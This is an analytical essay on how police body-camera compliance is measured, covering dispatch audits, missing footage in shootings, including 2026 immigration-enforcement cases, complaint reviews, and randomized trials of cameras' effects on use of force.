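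This 8 percent is not comparable with the rates from dispatch audits. If the reviewers drew their sample from recordings, they could tell that a camera was off only when another camera was on or the officer switched it on later. Uses of force also made up 29 percent of the sample but surely a much smaller share of police work, so the mix of cases differs too.

Officers did not activate their cameras before the encounter in 26 percent of the 74 use-of-force cases, and the reviewers judged six of these failures unjustified. They also judged six obstructed lenses, eight muted microphones and eight cameras switched off early to be unjustified. The police suggested that officers were still learning to use the devices. Schneider and Laming reply that switching off a camera or covering its lens without justification suggests wrongdoing, not a learning error.

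That inference seems too hasty for the obstructed lenses. Auditors in Kansas City also found a few videos with a blocked view and attributed this to where officers wore their cameras. Those segments showed no contact with the public. An early shutoff during a use of force is harder to explain by inexperience, but a count of eight is not enough to tell whether an officer thought the incident was over or wanted it off camera.

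### What the event list leaves out

An audit that starts from a dispatch list can find missing video only for events on that list. Officers also pull over cars, check on bars and respond to people who wave them down in the street, all without being dispatched. Victoria's rules require officers to record vehicle stops, random breath tests and requests for help from passers-by. The audit listed only dispatched jobs, so its 16.4 percent figure provides little information about any of these. New York's review has the same limit because it began with 911 dispatches.

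Kansas City's dispatch system also lists activity that officers start themselves, which accounted for 24 of the 137 entries without video. Philadelphia's incident reports include such encounters too. In the 18th District, the sample contained 12 security checks of places such as bars, stores and public transit, and officers had recorded three of them, according to Tooley and Zajac's *BWC Audit Report 18th District*. The nine unrecorded checks were the largest group among the district's 23 unrecorded encounters, and a list of 911 calls would probably have left most of them out. The finding allowed the auditors to recommend specifically that officers be reminded at roll call to record security checks.

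If an officer stops someone, leaves the camera off and tells no one, the stop appears in neither the dispatch log nor the incident reports. An officer who wants to hide an encounter has as much reason to skip the report as to skip the video. These audits therefore measure how often officers record events that are logged or reported, and cannot rule out a higher rate of missing footage among events that aren't.

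Dispatched events are safer in this respect because a call from the public creates an entry before any officer arrives. But police may still handle the list before it reaches the auditor. Philadelphia's police did not share 25 of the 150 incident reports that the Citizens Police Oversight Commission had selected in the 22nd District, 9 of 75 in the 18th, and 2 of 75 in the 24th. The commission says the two in the 24th were confidential.

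The auditors left the withheld reports out of their calculations, in effect assuming that they resemble the others. If footage had been required for all 25 of the 22nd District's withheld reports and existed for all of them, the district's rate would have been 48 of 108, or 44 percent. If it had been required for all 25 and existed for none, the rate would have been 21 percent. The district would have had the lowest rate of the four in either case.

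Dispatch lists can omit events, and they can also include events that needed no recording. An auditor has to remove the latter, because each canceled call left in the list looks like a missing video. But whoever decides what to remove can influence the result. Victoria's auditors consulted the police force they were auditing about which job types to exclude. This was sensible because the force knows what its job codes mean, but the force also had an interest in a short list. The auditors made the final choice themselves and published the steps.

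### Why the rates do not form a league table

Taken at face value, the results would put Victoria first and Philadelphia's 22nd District last:

| Place and period | Source of the event list | Events that needed no recording | Share with footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, March 2021 | Dispatched jobs | Removed by job type | 84% of officer attendances, 90% of jobs |
| Kansas City, July and August 2021 | Dispatches, including activity officers started | Partly removed | 80% |
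| New York, review published in 2025 | 911 dispatches | Apparently left in | 64% |
| Atlanta, November 2017 to May 2018 | Dispatched calls | Left in | 33% |
| Philadelphia, 22nd District, April and June 2025 | Incident reports by officers | Removed one by one | 28% |

The recording rates for Atlanta and Philadelphia's 22nd District are 5 points apart, but the auditors calculated them differently. If Philadelphia's auditors had counted every incident report, as Atlanta's counted every call, the district's rate would have been 18 percent (23 of 125). If Atlanta's auditors had removed the fifth of calls that staff thought needed no video, the city's rate could have been as high as 41 percent. Using the same method for both would widen the gap to between 13 and 15 points.

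The rate also depends on what an audit counts. Victoria's sample gives two rates, one if every officer at a job has to record and another if only one does. In Philadelphia's 24th District, 88 percent of stops had at least one video, but only 71 percent of the officers present with cameras had recorded. A city that reports the share of stops with a video will nearly always look better than one that reports the share of officers who recorded.

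A department's compliance rate also depends on how much its policy requires officers to record. Kansas City's policy requires recording during all calls for service and all activity that officers start, with some exceptions. A department with such a demanding rule can have more footage but a lower compliance rate than a department with a lax one. Managers in Kansas City told the auditors they were considering narrowing the policy because the current one would require too much data storage. Narrowing it would raise the compliance rate even if officers recorded as much as before.

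Small samples add uncertainty even within one city. The 62 percent from Philadelphia's 18th District is based on 61 encounters and has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 73 percent, so chance might explain its difference from the 15th. Chance probably doesn't explain the 28 percent in the 22nd, which has an interval of about 19 to 38 percent. The 24th District's 88 percent is hard to compare with the others because it covers only vehicle stops.

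Comparing a department's audits over time is more reliable, as long as the auditors keep the same list, exclusions and unit. The Philadelphia commission plans to audit its four districts again.

### How the departments replied

In their published replies, none of the departments disputed the main finding, but several proposed remedies that would not detect missing footage. Atlanta's police chief had asked for the 2018 audit, and the department agreed to track the number of videos against the number of dispatched calls. But its most concrete promise was that a sergeant in each zone would audit 25 recordings every two weeks, which would not reveal calls that were never recorded because the sample is drawn from existing videos.

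Comparing the number of videos with the number of calls can reveal a severe shortage, as in Atlanta, but only matching videos to jobs can show that a particular job has no video. Kansas City's auditors recommended that the police compare the two totals and look into significant discrepancies. That comparison would have shown almost no discrepancy in Victoria in March 2021, when there were 99.9 videos for every 100 jobs, but officers still failed to record at about one in six of the attendances that required it.

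Kansas City's police managers attributed the missing footage to officers still learning to use the cameras. This is plausible, since some divisions had received their cameras only a few months before, but the auditors could not determine the cause. The same explanation would not apply to Philadelphia's 22nd District, where police had begun testing cameras in 2014.

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesperson for the Philadelphia police, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that failing to activate a camera when required violates department policy. He added that the 22nd is one of the city's busiest districts and produces tens of thousands of recordings a year. A busy district can produce that many even at a low recording rate, so the total is a poor guide to what is missing. The department is responding with roll-call reminders, more training and reviews of footage by supervisors.

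The NYPD agreed to write a formal policy for its dispatch reviews, including a sampling plan and a rule for replacing sampled events that did not require recording. It also agreed to investigate why some boroughs and precincts have lower activation rates, and to combine results from its separate camera reviews to reveal patterns. These changes would make its next figure easier to interpret than the 36 percent.

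Victoria Police took more than three years to produce a dashboard for supervisors, largely because it struggled to find a dataset to measure the footage against. The version it introduced in October 2021 still could not show whether officers had recorded every required incident. The force told the auditors that it was considering adding the ePDR data, the job records they had used to find the gaps. It accepted in principle that it needs a monitoring tool built on a list of all the events that officers must record, but rejected a policy of regularly reviewing the logs that show who has viewed or changed footage.

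## Missing footage in shootings, uses of force and complaints

A dispatch audit gives a noise complaint the same weight as a shooting. For the most serious events, auditors can instead compare footage with the files that police departments and their overseers open after a critical incident or a complaint. This works well for shootings, which leave wounds, spent cartridges and often witnesses, so investigators usually know that one happened even if no camera was running. Lesser uses of force are easier to miss, because many are recorded only if an officer reports them or somebody complains.

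### Serious force in Los Angeles

In 2021, the inspector general who oversees the Los Angeles police reviewed 53 cases of serious force, 33 of them shootings, that had come before the city's civilian Police Commission since June 2020. The office counted 262 officers as substantially involved, of whom 218 had a body camera and a duty to activate it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras*. Seven of the 218 never activated their cameras and 41 did so late without justification, 22 percent in all.

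Lateness accounts for most of that 22 percent, since only 3 percent of the officers failed to record at all. Those seven failures left at most seven cases without any body-camera video, and probably fewer, because an average case involved about five officers.

A late start can matter a great deal, because the force may come within seconds of an officer's arrival. Los Angeles cameras have a buffer that saves the two minutes before activation, but it was missing or incomplete in 51 recordings, or 24 percent. In all but one of these, the officer had not kept the camera powered on. Department rules had required officers in the field to keep their cameras on since 2018, and 33 of the 51 recordings involved officers in the field.

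Between 58 and 99 of the 218 officers (27 to 45 percent) recorded late, recorded nothing or had an incomplete buffer. The total is a range because some officers without a full buffer may also have started recording late. Not all of them lost footage of the force itself, but the 22 percent figure excludes some who may have lost footage of what led up to it.

### The shooting of Justine Ruszczyk Damond

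On the night of July 15, 2017, Justine Ruszczyk Damond called 911 to report a possible assault in the alley behind her house in Minneapolis. Two officers, Matthew Harrity and Mohamed Noor, drove down the alley and found nobody. Damond then walked up to the driver's side of their car. Noor, in the passenger seat, fired once past Harrity through the open window and killed her. Both officers wore body cameras, but neither had turned his on before the shot, and the car's camera was not recording.

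At his trial in 2019, Noor testified that he had heard a loud bang on the car, seen fear on his partner's face and seen a woman raise her arm. Prosecutors disputed that Damond had touched the car, noting that investigators had not found her fingerprints on it. A recording with sound might have settled the dispute. Without one, the jury relied on testimony and forensic evidence, and convicted Noor of third-degree murder and manslaughter. Minnesota's Supreme Court overturned the murder conviction in 2021 over how the law defines that crime, but the manslaughter conviction stood.

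The lack of video did not prevent Noor's conviction, because nobody disputed who had fired or whom he had hit. His claim of self-defense depended on the few seconds before the shot, which remained uncertain.

Eleven days after the shooting, the Minneapolis police announced a stricter rule. The old rule listed the kinds of events officers had to record, so they had to judge whether a call had become one of them. The new rule required them to activate their cameras whenever they responded to a dispatched call or began an activity of their own. The change also made compliance easier to audit, since an auditor could expect a video for every dispatched call.

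### Shootings by immigration officers in 2026

Two Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agencies carry out most federal immigration enforcement: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol. Federal immigration officers have been involved in more than two dozen shootings during the Trump administration's crackdown, according to NPR's *ICE says it has enough body cameras now*. In several of the best-known cases, the officers had no body cameras.

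ICE officials told lawmakers in February that the agency had 3,000 cameras for 13,000 officers. Tom Homan, the White House border czar, said hundreds of cameras went to Minnesota after two killings there in January, but there were not enough for every ICE agent, according to NPR's *DHS pledged body cams for all immigration agents* (2026).

In July, ICE officers in Houston shot and killed Lorenzo Salgado Araujo in his work van. The officers had neither body cameras nor dashboard cameras, according to *ICE's Body Cameras Have an Off Switch* (Manríquez, 2026). Six days later, officers without cameras killed a Colombian man, Durán Guerrero, in Biddeford, Maine.

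DHS said that every ICE office had received cameras by August 5, according to WGAU's *ICE rejects suggestion that its officers wear body cameras that automatically activate* (2026). On September 20, an ICE officer who was not wearing a camera shot a Venezuelan delivery driver in Austin, Texas, according to sources cited in CBS News' *ICE officer who shot Venezuelan man in Texas*. ICE was still training officers to use the cameras in October, so an office could have cameras that its officers were not yet wearing.

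Under ICE's rules, only one member of each team in the field has to wear a camera, according to the Washington Examiner's *ICE policy under Trump prohibits automatic release of body camera footage*. An officer who fires a gun while not wearing one may therefore not have broken any recording rule.

Accounts differ on whether immigration officers wore body cameras during the first of the January killings. Reason's *The Minneapolis Shootings Underline the Advantages of Body Cameras* (2026) states that Jonathan Ross, the ICE agent who shot Renée Good, filmed the encounter with a cellphone, not a body camera. NPR wrote in September that officers were wearing cameras in both killings. These accounts could both be true if another officer wore one. But the same NPR article cites court records stating that ICE's St. Paul field office had no body cameras during the Minneapolis operation, which fits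 Reason's more specific account.

Cameras were recording when federal officers killed Alex Pretti on January 24. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, quickly said that Pretti had attacked officers and brandished a weapon. CBP's internal oversight office then reviewed the body-camera footage and agency documents and wrote a preliminary assessment, which Bustillo (2026) describes in *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti's death*.

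During an enforcement operation, an officer pushed away two women who were blowing whistles, and one of them ran to Pretti. The officer tried to move her and Pretti out of the road and used pepper spray on both when they stayed. Officers tried to take Pretti into custody, and he resisted. During the struggle, an agent yelled several times that Pretti had a gun. About five seconds later, an agent and an officer fired. Afterwards, an agent said he had Pretti's firearm.

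The assessment contradicts Noem's account by omission, since it mentions no attack on officers and no threat with a weapon. It is a summary by the agency whose officers fired, and an eyewitness disputed that Pretti resisted at all. Bystanders' videos, which the agency did not control, show him holding only a phone before at least six officers tackled him. The videos would have cast doubt on the official account even if every body camera had been off.

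The public learned of the assessment when people in Congress showed reporters a notice from CBP. The law requires CBP to notify congressional committees within 72 hours of a death in its custody, according to the Associated Press' *2 federal officers fired shots during encounter that killed Alex Pretti* (2026).

### Footage that exists but stays with the agency

By August, CBP had still not released its video of Pretti's death. Commissioner Rodney Scott told lawmakers that the footage was part of an investigation, according to the Associated Press' *ICE says it expects to equip every field officer with body cameras* (2026).

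State investigators also had trouble getting the evidence, and in March Minnesota sued the federal government for access to material on the Good and Pretti killings. In July, prosecutors announced that they had obtained hard drives of evidence on both killings and on the shooting of a third person, Julio Sosa-Celis (Marcelo and Boone, 2026, *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in investigation into protest shooting deaths*). The material included body-camera video, but the transfers stopped soon afterwards, according to ABC News' *Trump administration stopped sharing evidence in Good and Pretti killings* (2026). The state was still seeking the officers' phones and recordings of key interviews. The Justice Department argued that it may decline such requests, and that no court case was under way when Minnesota made them. By late October, prosecutors had charged no one in either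 killing.

Withheld footage may be as little use to an investigator as footage that was never recorded, but a judge can order an agency to release what it has withheld. In February, a federal judge ordered the release of body-camera video from the shooting of Marimar Martinez in Chicago, and it contradicted the government's account of a collision, according to Manríquez.

An agency can also release only part of the footage it has. In September 2017, New York police shot and killed Miguel Richards in his bedroom, where he was holding a small folding knife. It was the city's first police killing recorded by a body camera. *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) describes how the department posted a compilation from four officers' cameras a week later, and the police commissioner praised the officers' restraint. Richards's father later learned that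 the department had not released all the footage. Viewers of such a compilation, like viewers of selectively recorded video, see only part of what happened, but here the department chose that part after it knew what had happened.

ICE's policy calls for the quick release of footage after a serious injury or a death in custody when officials decide that release is in the "best interests of the agency." David Venturella, ICE's acting director, told the Associated Press that the policy's restrictions protect investigations and privacy. He also objected that the AP's reporting had confused this provision with ICE's wider power to release footage.

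These shootings had different kinds of gap:

| Shooting | Body cameras | Official footage |
|---|---|---|
| Justine Ruszczyk Damond, Minneapolis, July 2017 | Worn, but off until after the shot | None of the shooting |
| Renée Good, Minneapolis, January 2026 | None on the officer who fired | The officer's phone video |
| Alex Pretti, Minneapolis, January 2026 | Worn and recording | Unreleased as of August |
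| Lorenzo Salgado Araujo, Houston, July 2026 | None | None |
| Durán Guerrero, Biddeford, July 2026 | None | None |
| Delivery driver, Austin, September 2026 | None on the officer who fired, according to sources | No video from that officer's body camera |
| Oscar Belgal, the Bronx, October 2026 | Recording, according to the DHS secretary | Unreleased eight days later |

Damond's shooting is the only one in the table that would clearly have been recorded under a stricter activation rule or with an automatic trigger. More cameras might have recorded the shootings in Houston, Biddeford and Austin. Neither change would make the footage of Pretti's death public.

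### Whether ICE can tell that its officers record

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied how both immigration agencies manage their camera programs. It released its report, *Federal Law Enforcement* (GAO-26-108157), on October 14, 2026. The report does not examine the shootings of Good or Salgado Araujo.

GAO found that ICE lacks "reasonable assurance" that its officers record when policy requires it, according to Manríquez. ICE relies on officers to start recording and on supervisors to check that they did. Program officials told GAO that it was unreasonable to expect supervisors to confirm every activation, because there is so much footage and the case-management systems do not connect to the video system. Victoria's auditors faced a similar obstacle because half the videos had no dispatch number. GAO's finding is about whether ICE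 can detect missing recordings, not how many there are.

Staff at six of the ten sites GAO reviewed were unsure when they had to turn on their cameras, according to *ICE says no to automatic body-cams* (Walker, 2026). They named vehicle searches, custody interviews and detainee transport as unclear cases. At one ICE location, staff had cameras and had finished their training but had not begun recording because nobody could tell them when they should. GAO notes that most CBP and ICE offices have no guidance specific to their work.

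ICE issued no written reprimands for breaking camera rules from the start of its program through September 2025, and CBP issued one. These numbers are poor evidence of compliance, because an agency that cannot tell which recordings are missing will find few officers to reprimand.

CBP's cameras start automatically when an officer draws a firearm or turns on emergency lights. ICE buys cameras from the same manufacturer, Axon. DHS's science office tested the automatic feature and found that it met expectations. GAO recommended that ICE adopt further controls, such as automatic activation, and argued that they would help most when the need for force arises unexpectedly.

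DHS accepted GAO's six other recommendations but rejected this one. In its August 28 letter, DHS warned of false activations "during routine movement" and of accidental recordings of informants, victims or people engaged in protected speech. It concluded that the risks outweigh the benefits and asked GAO to close the matter. It also noted that officers must already turn their cameras on at the start of planned operations.

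The Highland County Press' *Nonpartisan government watchdog recommends automated activation of ICE body cameras* reports that GAO refused to close its recommendation because DHS had neither identified any setting where automatic activation could work nor proposed another way to make sure officers record.

The privacy objection has some force for emergency lights, which officers may use on the way to a sensitive meeting, but it is much weaker for a drawn firearm. If an officer draws a gun near an informant, investigators will probably need to reconstruct the encounter, and DHS could restrict access to the recording afterwards. The rule for planned operations doesn't cover an unplanned confrontation, which is the case GAO had in mind. Field evaluations are better evidence of how reliably the triggers work than either side's letter.

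### When a complaint depends on the missing video

The Human Rights Commission in Suffolk County, New York, reviews how the police department's Internal Affairs Bureau handles complaints against officers. It found breaches of body-camera policy in 83 of 268 cases (31 percent) in the year to May 2025 and in 179 of 336 (53 percent) the following year, according to *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers* (O'Keeffe, 2026).

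Many of these cases may have had video, because the most common breach in both years was a muted microphone, followed by cameras that officers had turned off or never activated. Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, had described all 83 of the earlier cases as failures to activate, which does not fit the later account. A muted video may show whether an officer pushed someone, but it is little help with a complaint about an insult or a threat.

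The rise from 31 to 53 percent could reflect worse compliance, closer checking or both. The police department says it has expanded its reviews, and Internal Affairs had agreed to treat a failure to activate as a separate allegation of misconduct. Those changes might have put more breaches in the files even if officers behaved as before. Frederick Brewington, a civil rights attorney, blames a lack of accountability and doubts that officers are still learning to use the cameras, which the county introduced in 2022. The department has since changed the mute control so that officers have to hold it down, which prevents them from forgetting to turn the sound back on.

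Lou Civello, the president of the police union, compared the 179 cases with the tens of thousands of police interactions that year. This comparison is misleading because the commission monitored only 336 cases, and it found breaches in 179 of them. But Brewington's side cannot apply the 53 percent rate to all police work either, because the encounters people complain about are unusual. Civello also noted that officers sometimes have to switch their cameras off, and that technical faults cause other gaps.

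The commission endorsed 87 percent of Internal Affairs' complaint outcomes in the first year and 92 percent in the second. In the first year, the two disagreed about complaints that Internal Affairs closed as unsubstantiated because video or sound was missing. Carolyn Peabody, who chairs the subcommittee that reviews the cases, told Newsday that failing to use a body camera obstructs justice.

In Zhao's terms, a complaint like this may be undecidable. Internal Affairs needs evidence to find that an officer used excessive force, and missing video alone is not enough, so it closes the complaint as unsubstantiated. But the officer under investigation also controlled the camera. If missing video leads to a closed complaint, and failing to record usually leads only to a warning, an officer who has done something wrong may be better off with no recording.

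Treating the failure to record as a separate allegation partly solves this. Investigators can often prove that an officer had a working camera and a duty to use it, even when they cannot prove what happened. The penalty has to be serious enough to matter, and in Suffolk the police have to negotiate discipline with the unions. Some legislatures go further and let courts apply a presumption against an officer who did not record.

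New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against the NYPD, offers some evidence of how much video helps. In 2024, the share of complaints it closed as "unable to determine" was nearly 20 percentage points below the average for the decade before body cameras, according to official Mohammad Khalid's testimony on citymeetings.nyc's *Improvements in investigation quality and use of body-worn camera footage*. The number of complaints closed because the board could not identify the officer also fell.

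Khalid's figures compare the years before and after cameras rather than complaints with and without video, and he also credited better training for investigators, so some of the 20 points may come from other changes. Comparing complaints with and without video in the same year would avoid that problem, but officers may be less likely to record the encounters that are hardest to judge, which could bias the comparison. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which is plausible because an investigator with video doesn't have to rely on two conflicting memories.

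### Are gaps commoner in serious incidents?

Footage of serious incidents could be missing more often or less often than other footage. A shooting can begin before an officer thinks of the camera, and an officer who expects to be in trouble has a motive to leave it off. But serious incidents also bring more officers and cameras to the scene, and everyone there knows that investigators will ask for the video.

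Figures from Los Angeles and Victoria do not establish whether officers record serious incidents more reliably than ordinary ones. In Los Angeles, 3 percent of officers in serious force cases recorded nothing, while officers in Victoria failed to record at 16 percent of the ordinary attendances that required it. But the two forces have different rules, and the Los Angeles figure leaves out officers who started recording late, such as a minute after a shooting. Including them raises the figure to 22 percent. That cannot be compared with Victoria's figure, which does not include late starts.

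A fair test would compare serious incidents with ordinary ones in one department, over one period, using one definition of failure and a list of incidents that the officers did not write. Toronto's police audit of June 2023 comes closest. Officers apparently failed to activate their cameras without justification in 6 of the 74 uses of force and 15 of the 180 other cases, or 8 percent of each. This is weak evidence that the rates are the same, because six cases are few and the sample probably left out encounters that no officer filmed.

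Current evidence, including the federal shootings, does not show whether officers are more likely to leave a camera off when they use serious force than when they answer an ordinary call. Reporters pay particular attention to killings without video, so the named federal cases are not a fair sample of the more than two dozen shootings. ICE's shortage of cameras is also enough to explain many of its gaps without any officer having decided not to record.

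## Trials and officer-level studies of who records and when

An audit can count missing videos, but it cannot show whether officers treat people differently when they choose what to record. Researchers have studied this with randomized trials, which randomly assign cameras to some shifts, officers or calls. Other studies track individual officers to identify who leaves the camera off and on what kinds of calls.

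### Ten trials with three kinds of result

Rialto, a California city with just over 50 front-line officers, ran the first randomized trial of police body cameras. On shifts with cameras, officers reported about half as many uses of force as on shifts without them. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analyzed ten trials with the same design, involving 2,122 officers in eight police departments.

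A weekly random draw decided which of the 4,915 shifts would have cameras. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter with the public from the moment they left the car, and tell people they were recording. They could switch the camera off only in agreed types of case, such as serious sexual violence or a meeting with an informant. On the other shifts, they were not to wear a camera.

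Across the ten trials, cameras made no detectable difference to the use of force. But the results varied between sites by more than chance would easily explain, so Ariel and colleagues grouped the sites by how well officers had kept to the plan:

| When officers chose whether to record | Sites | Officers | Reported force on camera shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
| On camera shifts only | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
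| On all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | No detectable difference |

The paper's abstract gives four sites with the 71 percent rise, which would make eleven sites in total, but the main text and the list of sites both give three with that rise.

Unsurprisingly, the four sites where the plan broke down showed no difference. Camera shifts and other shifts are much the same if officers record when they like, regardless of the schedule.

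Part of the evidence on compliance came from camera metadata, the automatic log of when each device filmed. A shift counted as non-compliant if it was assigned no cameras but produced a minute of footage, or was assigned cameras but produced none. But at seven of the ten sites the police themselves said that the plan had broken down, and at two of the three strict sites the researchers relied on daily logs.

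The metadata test is also easy to pass, because an officer who met twenty people on a camera shift and recorded only one would count as compliant. The researchers had no list of encounters to compare with the footage, so "high compliance" is a much looser standard here than in a dispatch audit.

### Does the choice itself lead to more force?

The trials assigned cameras to shifts at random, so the comparison within each site is a randomized experiment, but they did not randomize which sites let officers choose. A department that enforces a strict rule for months may also supervise its officers more closely, and that might explain why cameras worked better there.

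The groups were also small. Two of the three strict sites had only 45 officers between them, and they may have been parts of one police force, since their populations and numbers of shifts were identical. The 37 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the third site, which had 115 officers. The strict protocol also combined recording with a spoken warning, which may account for some of the effect.

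Officers reported their own uses of force, and they had more reason to report a struggle if they had filmed it. Reported force could therefore rise on camera shifts even if actual force did not. This bias would also have raised the figure at the strict sites, but reported force fell there, so the bias casts more doubt on the 71 percent rise than on the 37 percent fall.

Another problem is that Ariel and colleagues measured force per arrest, which can rise simply because officers make fewer arrests. Suppose officers without cameras use force 10 times in 100 arrests. If cameras make them more cautious, they might make 80 arrests and still use force 10 times. The rate would rise from 10 to 12.5 percent, a 25 percent increase, with no additional force. This is plausible because an experiment in Mesa, Arizona, had found that officers without cameras were more likely to make arrests.

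Ariel and colleagues suspect that officers with a choice start recording when a situation is already turning violent. That could explain why the videos show a lot of force, but not why officers used more force on camera shifts overall, since random assignment should have spread volatile situations evenly between shifts with and without cameras. They also suggest that switching on a camera during a tense encounter may make the suspect more aggressive, which could raise the total use of force, but the trials did not test this.

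### No effect in Washington, a large one in Santa Catarina

A much bigger trial in Washington, D.C., assigned cameras by officer instead of by shift. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed both groups for at least seven months. They estimate that cameras added 74 uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, so the data are consistent with anything from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints didn't clearly change either.

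Washington's officers had little formal choice about when to record, because they had to start as soon as a dispatcher sent them to a call. Yokum and colleagues found no sign that many failed to do so. On 98 percent of days in 2016, there was on average at least one video for each call that an officer with a camera attended. But the number of videos can match the number of calls even when many calls have no video, as happened in Victoria, so these figures don't show how completely Washington's officers recorded. Yokum and colleagues leave the effect of officer discretion to future experiments.

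In Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil, cameras had a much larger effect. For *Monitoring Technology* (2021), Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues gave cameras to 150 randomly chosen officers out of 445 in five precincts for 14 weeks in 2018. Officers usually work in pairs or larger groups, so the study compared dispatches where at least one officer had been assigned a camera with dispatches where nobody had. Officers reported force at 0.69 percent of dispatches without a camera and 0.26 percent of those with one, a reduction of 61 percent.

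Officers recorded only 24 percent of dispatches in the camera group. Some of the rest did not require a recording, because the rule covered only dispatches that involved contact with the public. In the group without cameras, 47 percent of reports contained no information about the nature of the incident. If none of those incidents involved contact, about 53 percent of dispatches required a recording, and officers recorded a little under half of them.

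The 61 percent fall in force suggests that wearing a camera has an effect of its own, perhaps because somebody could start it at any moment. This result is hard to reconcile with Ariel and colleagues' view that a camera deters nobody if the officer doesn't record. If they were right, force would have fallen by less than half even if recording prevented every use of force, unless officers happened to record mainly the calls that would otherwise have turned violent.

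On two random days each week, nobody wore a camera, and the difference in force disappeared. This also suggests that the camera's presence mattered. The reduction came mostly from calls that dispatchers had rated low-risk. Barbosa and colleagues found no clear effect in high-risk calls, such as those with an armed suspect. Cameras may stop minor disputes from escalating while having little effect on the incidents most likely to end in a shooting.

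The 61 percent figure is less reliable than it sounds because force was rare. The data contain 17,665 dispatches, and the two rates imply that officers reported force at no more than about 80 of the dispatches in the main comparison.

The data on force also came from the officers' own reports. Barbosa and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since cameras led officers to write fuller reports. Reports of domestic violence, for example, rose by 69 percent. But an officer who has left the camera off might also leave force out of the report, because mentioning it would prompt a supervisor to ask for the video. Three quarters of the camera dispatches went unrecorded, so such omissions could account for part of the fall in reported force.

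### Phoenix and the effect of pressing the button

In *A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation*, Huff, Katz and Hedberg (2020) tried to measure the effect of recording separately from the effect of having a camera, using a trial in Phoenix, Arizona. Officers are more likely to record serious incidents, so comparing recorded incidents with unrecorded ones would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the random assignment of cameras as an *instrumental variable*.

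In an invented example, 12 percent of incidents end in an arrest when the officer has been assigned a camera and 10 percent when the officer has not. Officers with cameras switch them on in 40 percent of incidents. If a camera has no effect until it is recording, the whole difference of 2 percentage points must come from those incidents, so recording must have raised the chance of an arrest in them by 5 points (2 ÷ 0.4).

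In the real trial of 436 officers, recording was associated with more arrests, more use of force and fewer complaints. Being assigned a camera did not by itself have a detectable effect on arrests or complaints.

These estimates assume that a camera has no effect until someone switches it on, which the Santa Catarina results contradict. A result from Phoenix also casts doubt on this assumption. Officers there were less likely to have initiated the incidents that were recorded. But an officer usually decides to approach someone before starting to record, so recording can't have caused that decision, though wearing a camera might have. If wearing a camera changes behavior, the method wrongly attributes that change to recording.

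Relatively few officers wore cameras in the trial. According to CrimeSolutions, a U.S. Justice Department website that rates crime programs, the researchers asked 144 randomly chosen officers to volunteer, and only 47 agreed. Another 35 were then randomly chosen from officers who had not volunteered and were required to wear cameras. The analysis adjusts for volunteering, but more than half of the camera wearers had chosen to take part.

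### Why the trials disagree

One reason is that officers with and without cameras often work together. In Washington, about a third of calls had only officers with cameras, a third had only officers without them, and a third had both. So at about half of the calls attended by officers without cameras, a colleague had one. Martain, Harinam and Ariel (2021), in *Linking body worn camera activation with complaints*, put the figure at about 70 percent, citing an earlier report on the trial.

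If officers use force at 10 of every 1,000 calls when nobody has a camera and at 4 of every 1,000 when somebody does, the true reduction is 60 percent. A study that compares officers with and without cameras would find a smaller reduction, because officers without cameras sometimes work alongside colleagues who have them. If a colleague has a camera at half of these officers' calls, their average rate is 7 per 1,000, and the study finds a reduction from 7 to 4, or 43 percent. If a colleague has a camera at 70 percent of their calls, the reduction looks like 31 percent.

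Barbosa and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data. The 61 percent reduction shrank to 27 percent when they compared officers instead of dispatches, and to about 16 percent, no longer distinguishable from zero, when they compared days with cameras to days without.

Mixing can hide a modest effect, but it probably doesn't explain all of the difference between Washington and Santa Catarina. A 60 percent effect should still have appeared in Washington as a reduction of about a third or more, but the best estimate was a small increase. If cameras had also restrained officers who weren't wearing them, use of force should have fallen across the department after it introduced the cameras. Yokum and colleagues found no such change.

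The trial sites also differ. Washington's residents often film the police with their phones, and closed-circuit cameras are widespread, so body cameras may add little. Yokum and colleagues still found no effect on force used at night, when fewer other cameras can record what happens. In Santa Catarina, body cameras reduced force most in areas where officers had previously used it more. That trial also had close support from police commanders, which other departments may not provide.

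The two studies' results may also differ by chance. When Barbosa and colleagues pooled each officer's results over the whole trial, as the Washington study did, their estimate was so imprecise that the Washington result fell within its margin of error.

*Activation of Body-Worn Cameras* (Lawrence, McClure and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a Las Vegas trial of 416 officers, those with cameras had 12.5 percent fewer uses of force. According to Martain and colleagues, officers with cameras were present at only 19 percent of the incidents that the comparison group attended. Because this overlap was small, the true effect was probably not much larger than the measured one.

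Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* and concluded that it remains substantially uncertain whether cameras reduce force. They think the variation between studies may mean that cameras work under some conditions. Limiting officers' discretion over when to record could be one such condition, but a convincing test would have to assign the recording rule at random, which none of these trials did.

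### Some officers hardly ever record

Lawrence and colleagues followed 40 officers in Anaheim, California, for six months after they received cameras in 2015. Individual officers' average activation rates ranged from 0 to 72 percent. Martain and colleagues report that the group's overall rate rose from 3 to 54 percent without audits or reminders. In an earlier pilot in Phoenix, activation fell from 42 percent at the start to 13 percent the following year.

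Martain and colleagues studied the entire Queensland Police Service, a state force in Australia. In 2018, 6,333 officers made 1.72 million recordings, and officers attended dispatched calls 2.07 million times. Dividing recordings by attendances gives 83 percent, but Martain and colleagues warn that this overstates compliance, partly because traffic police make many recordings without being sent to a call.

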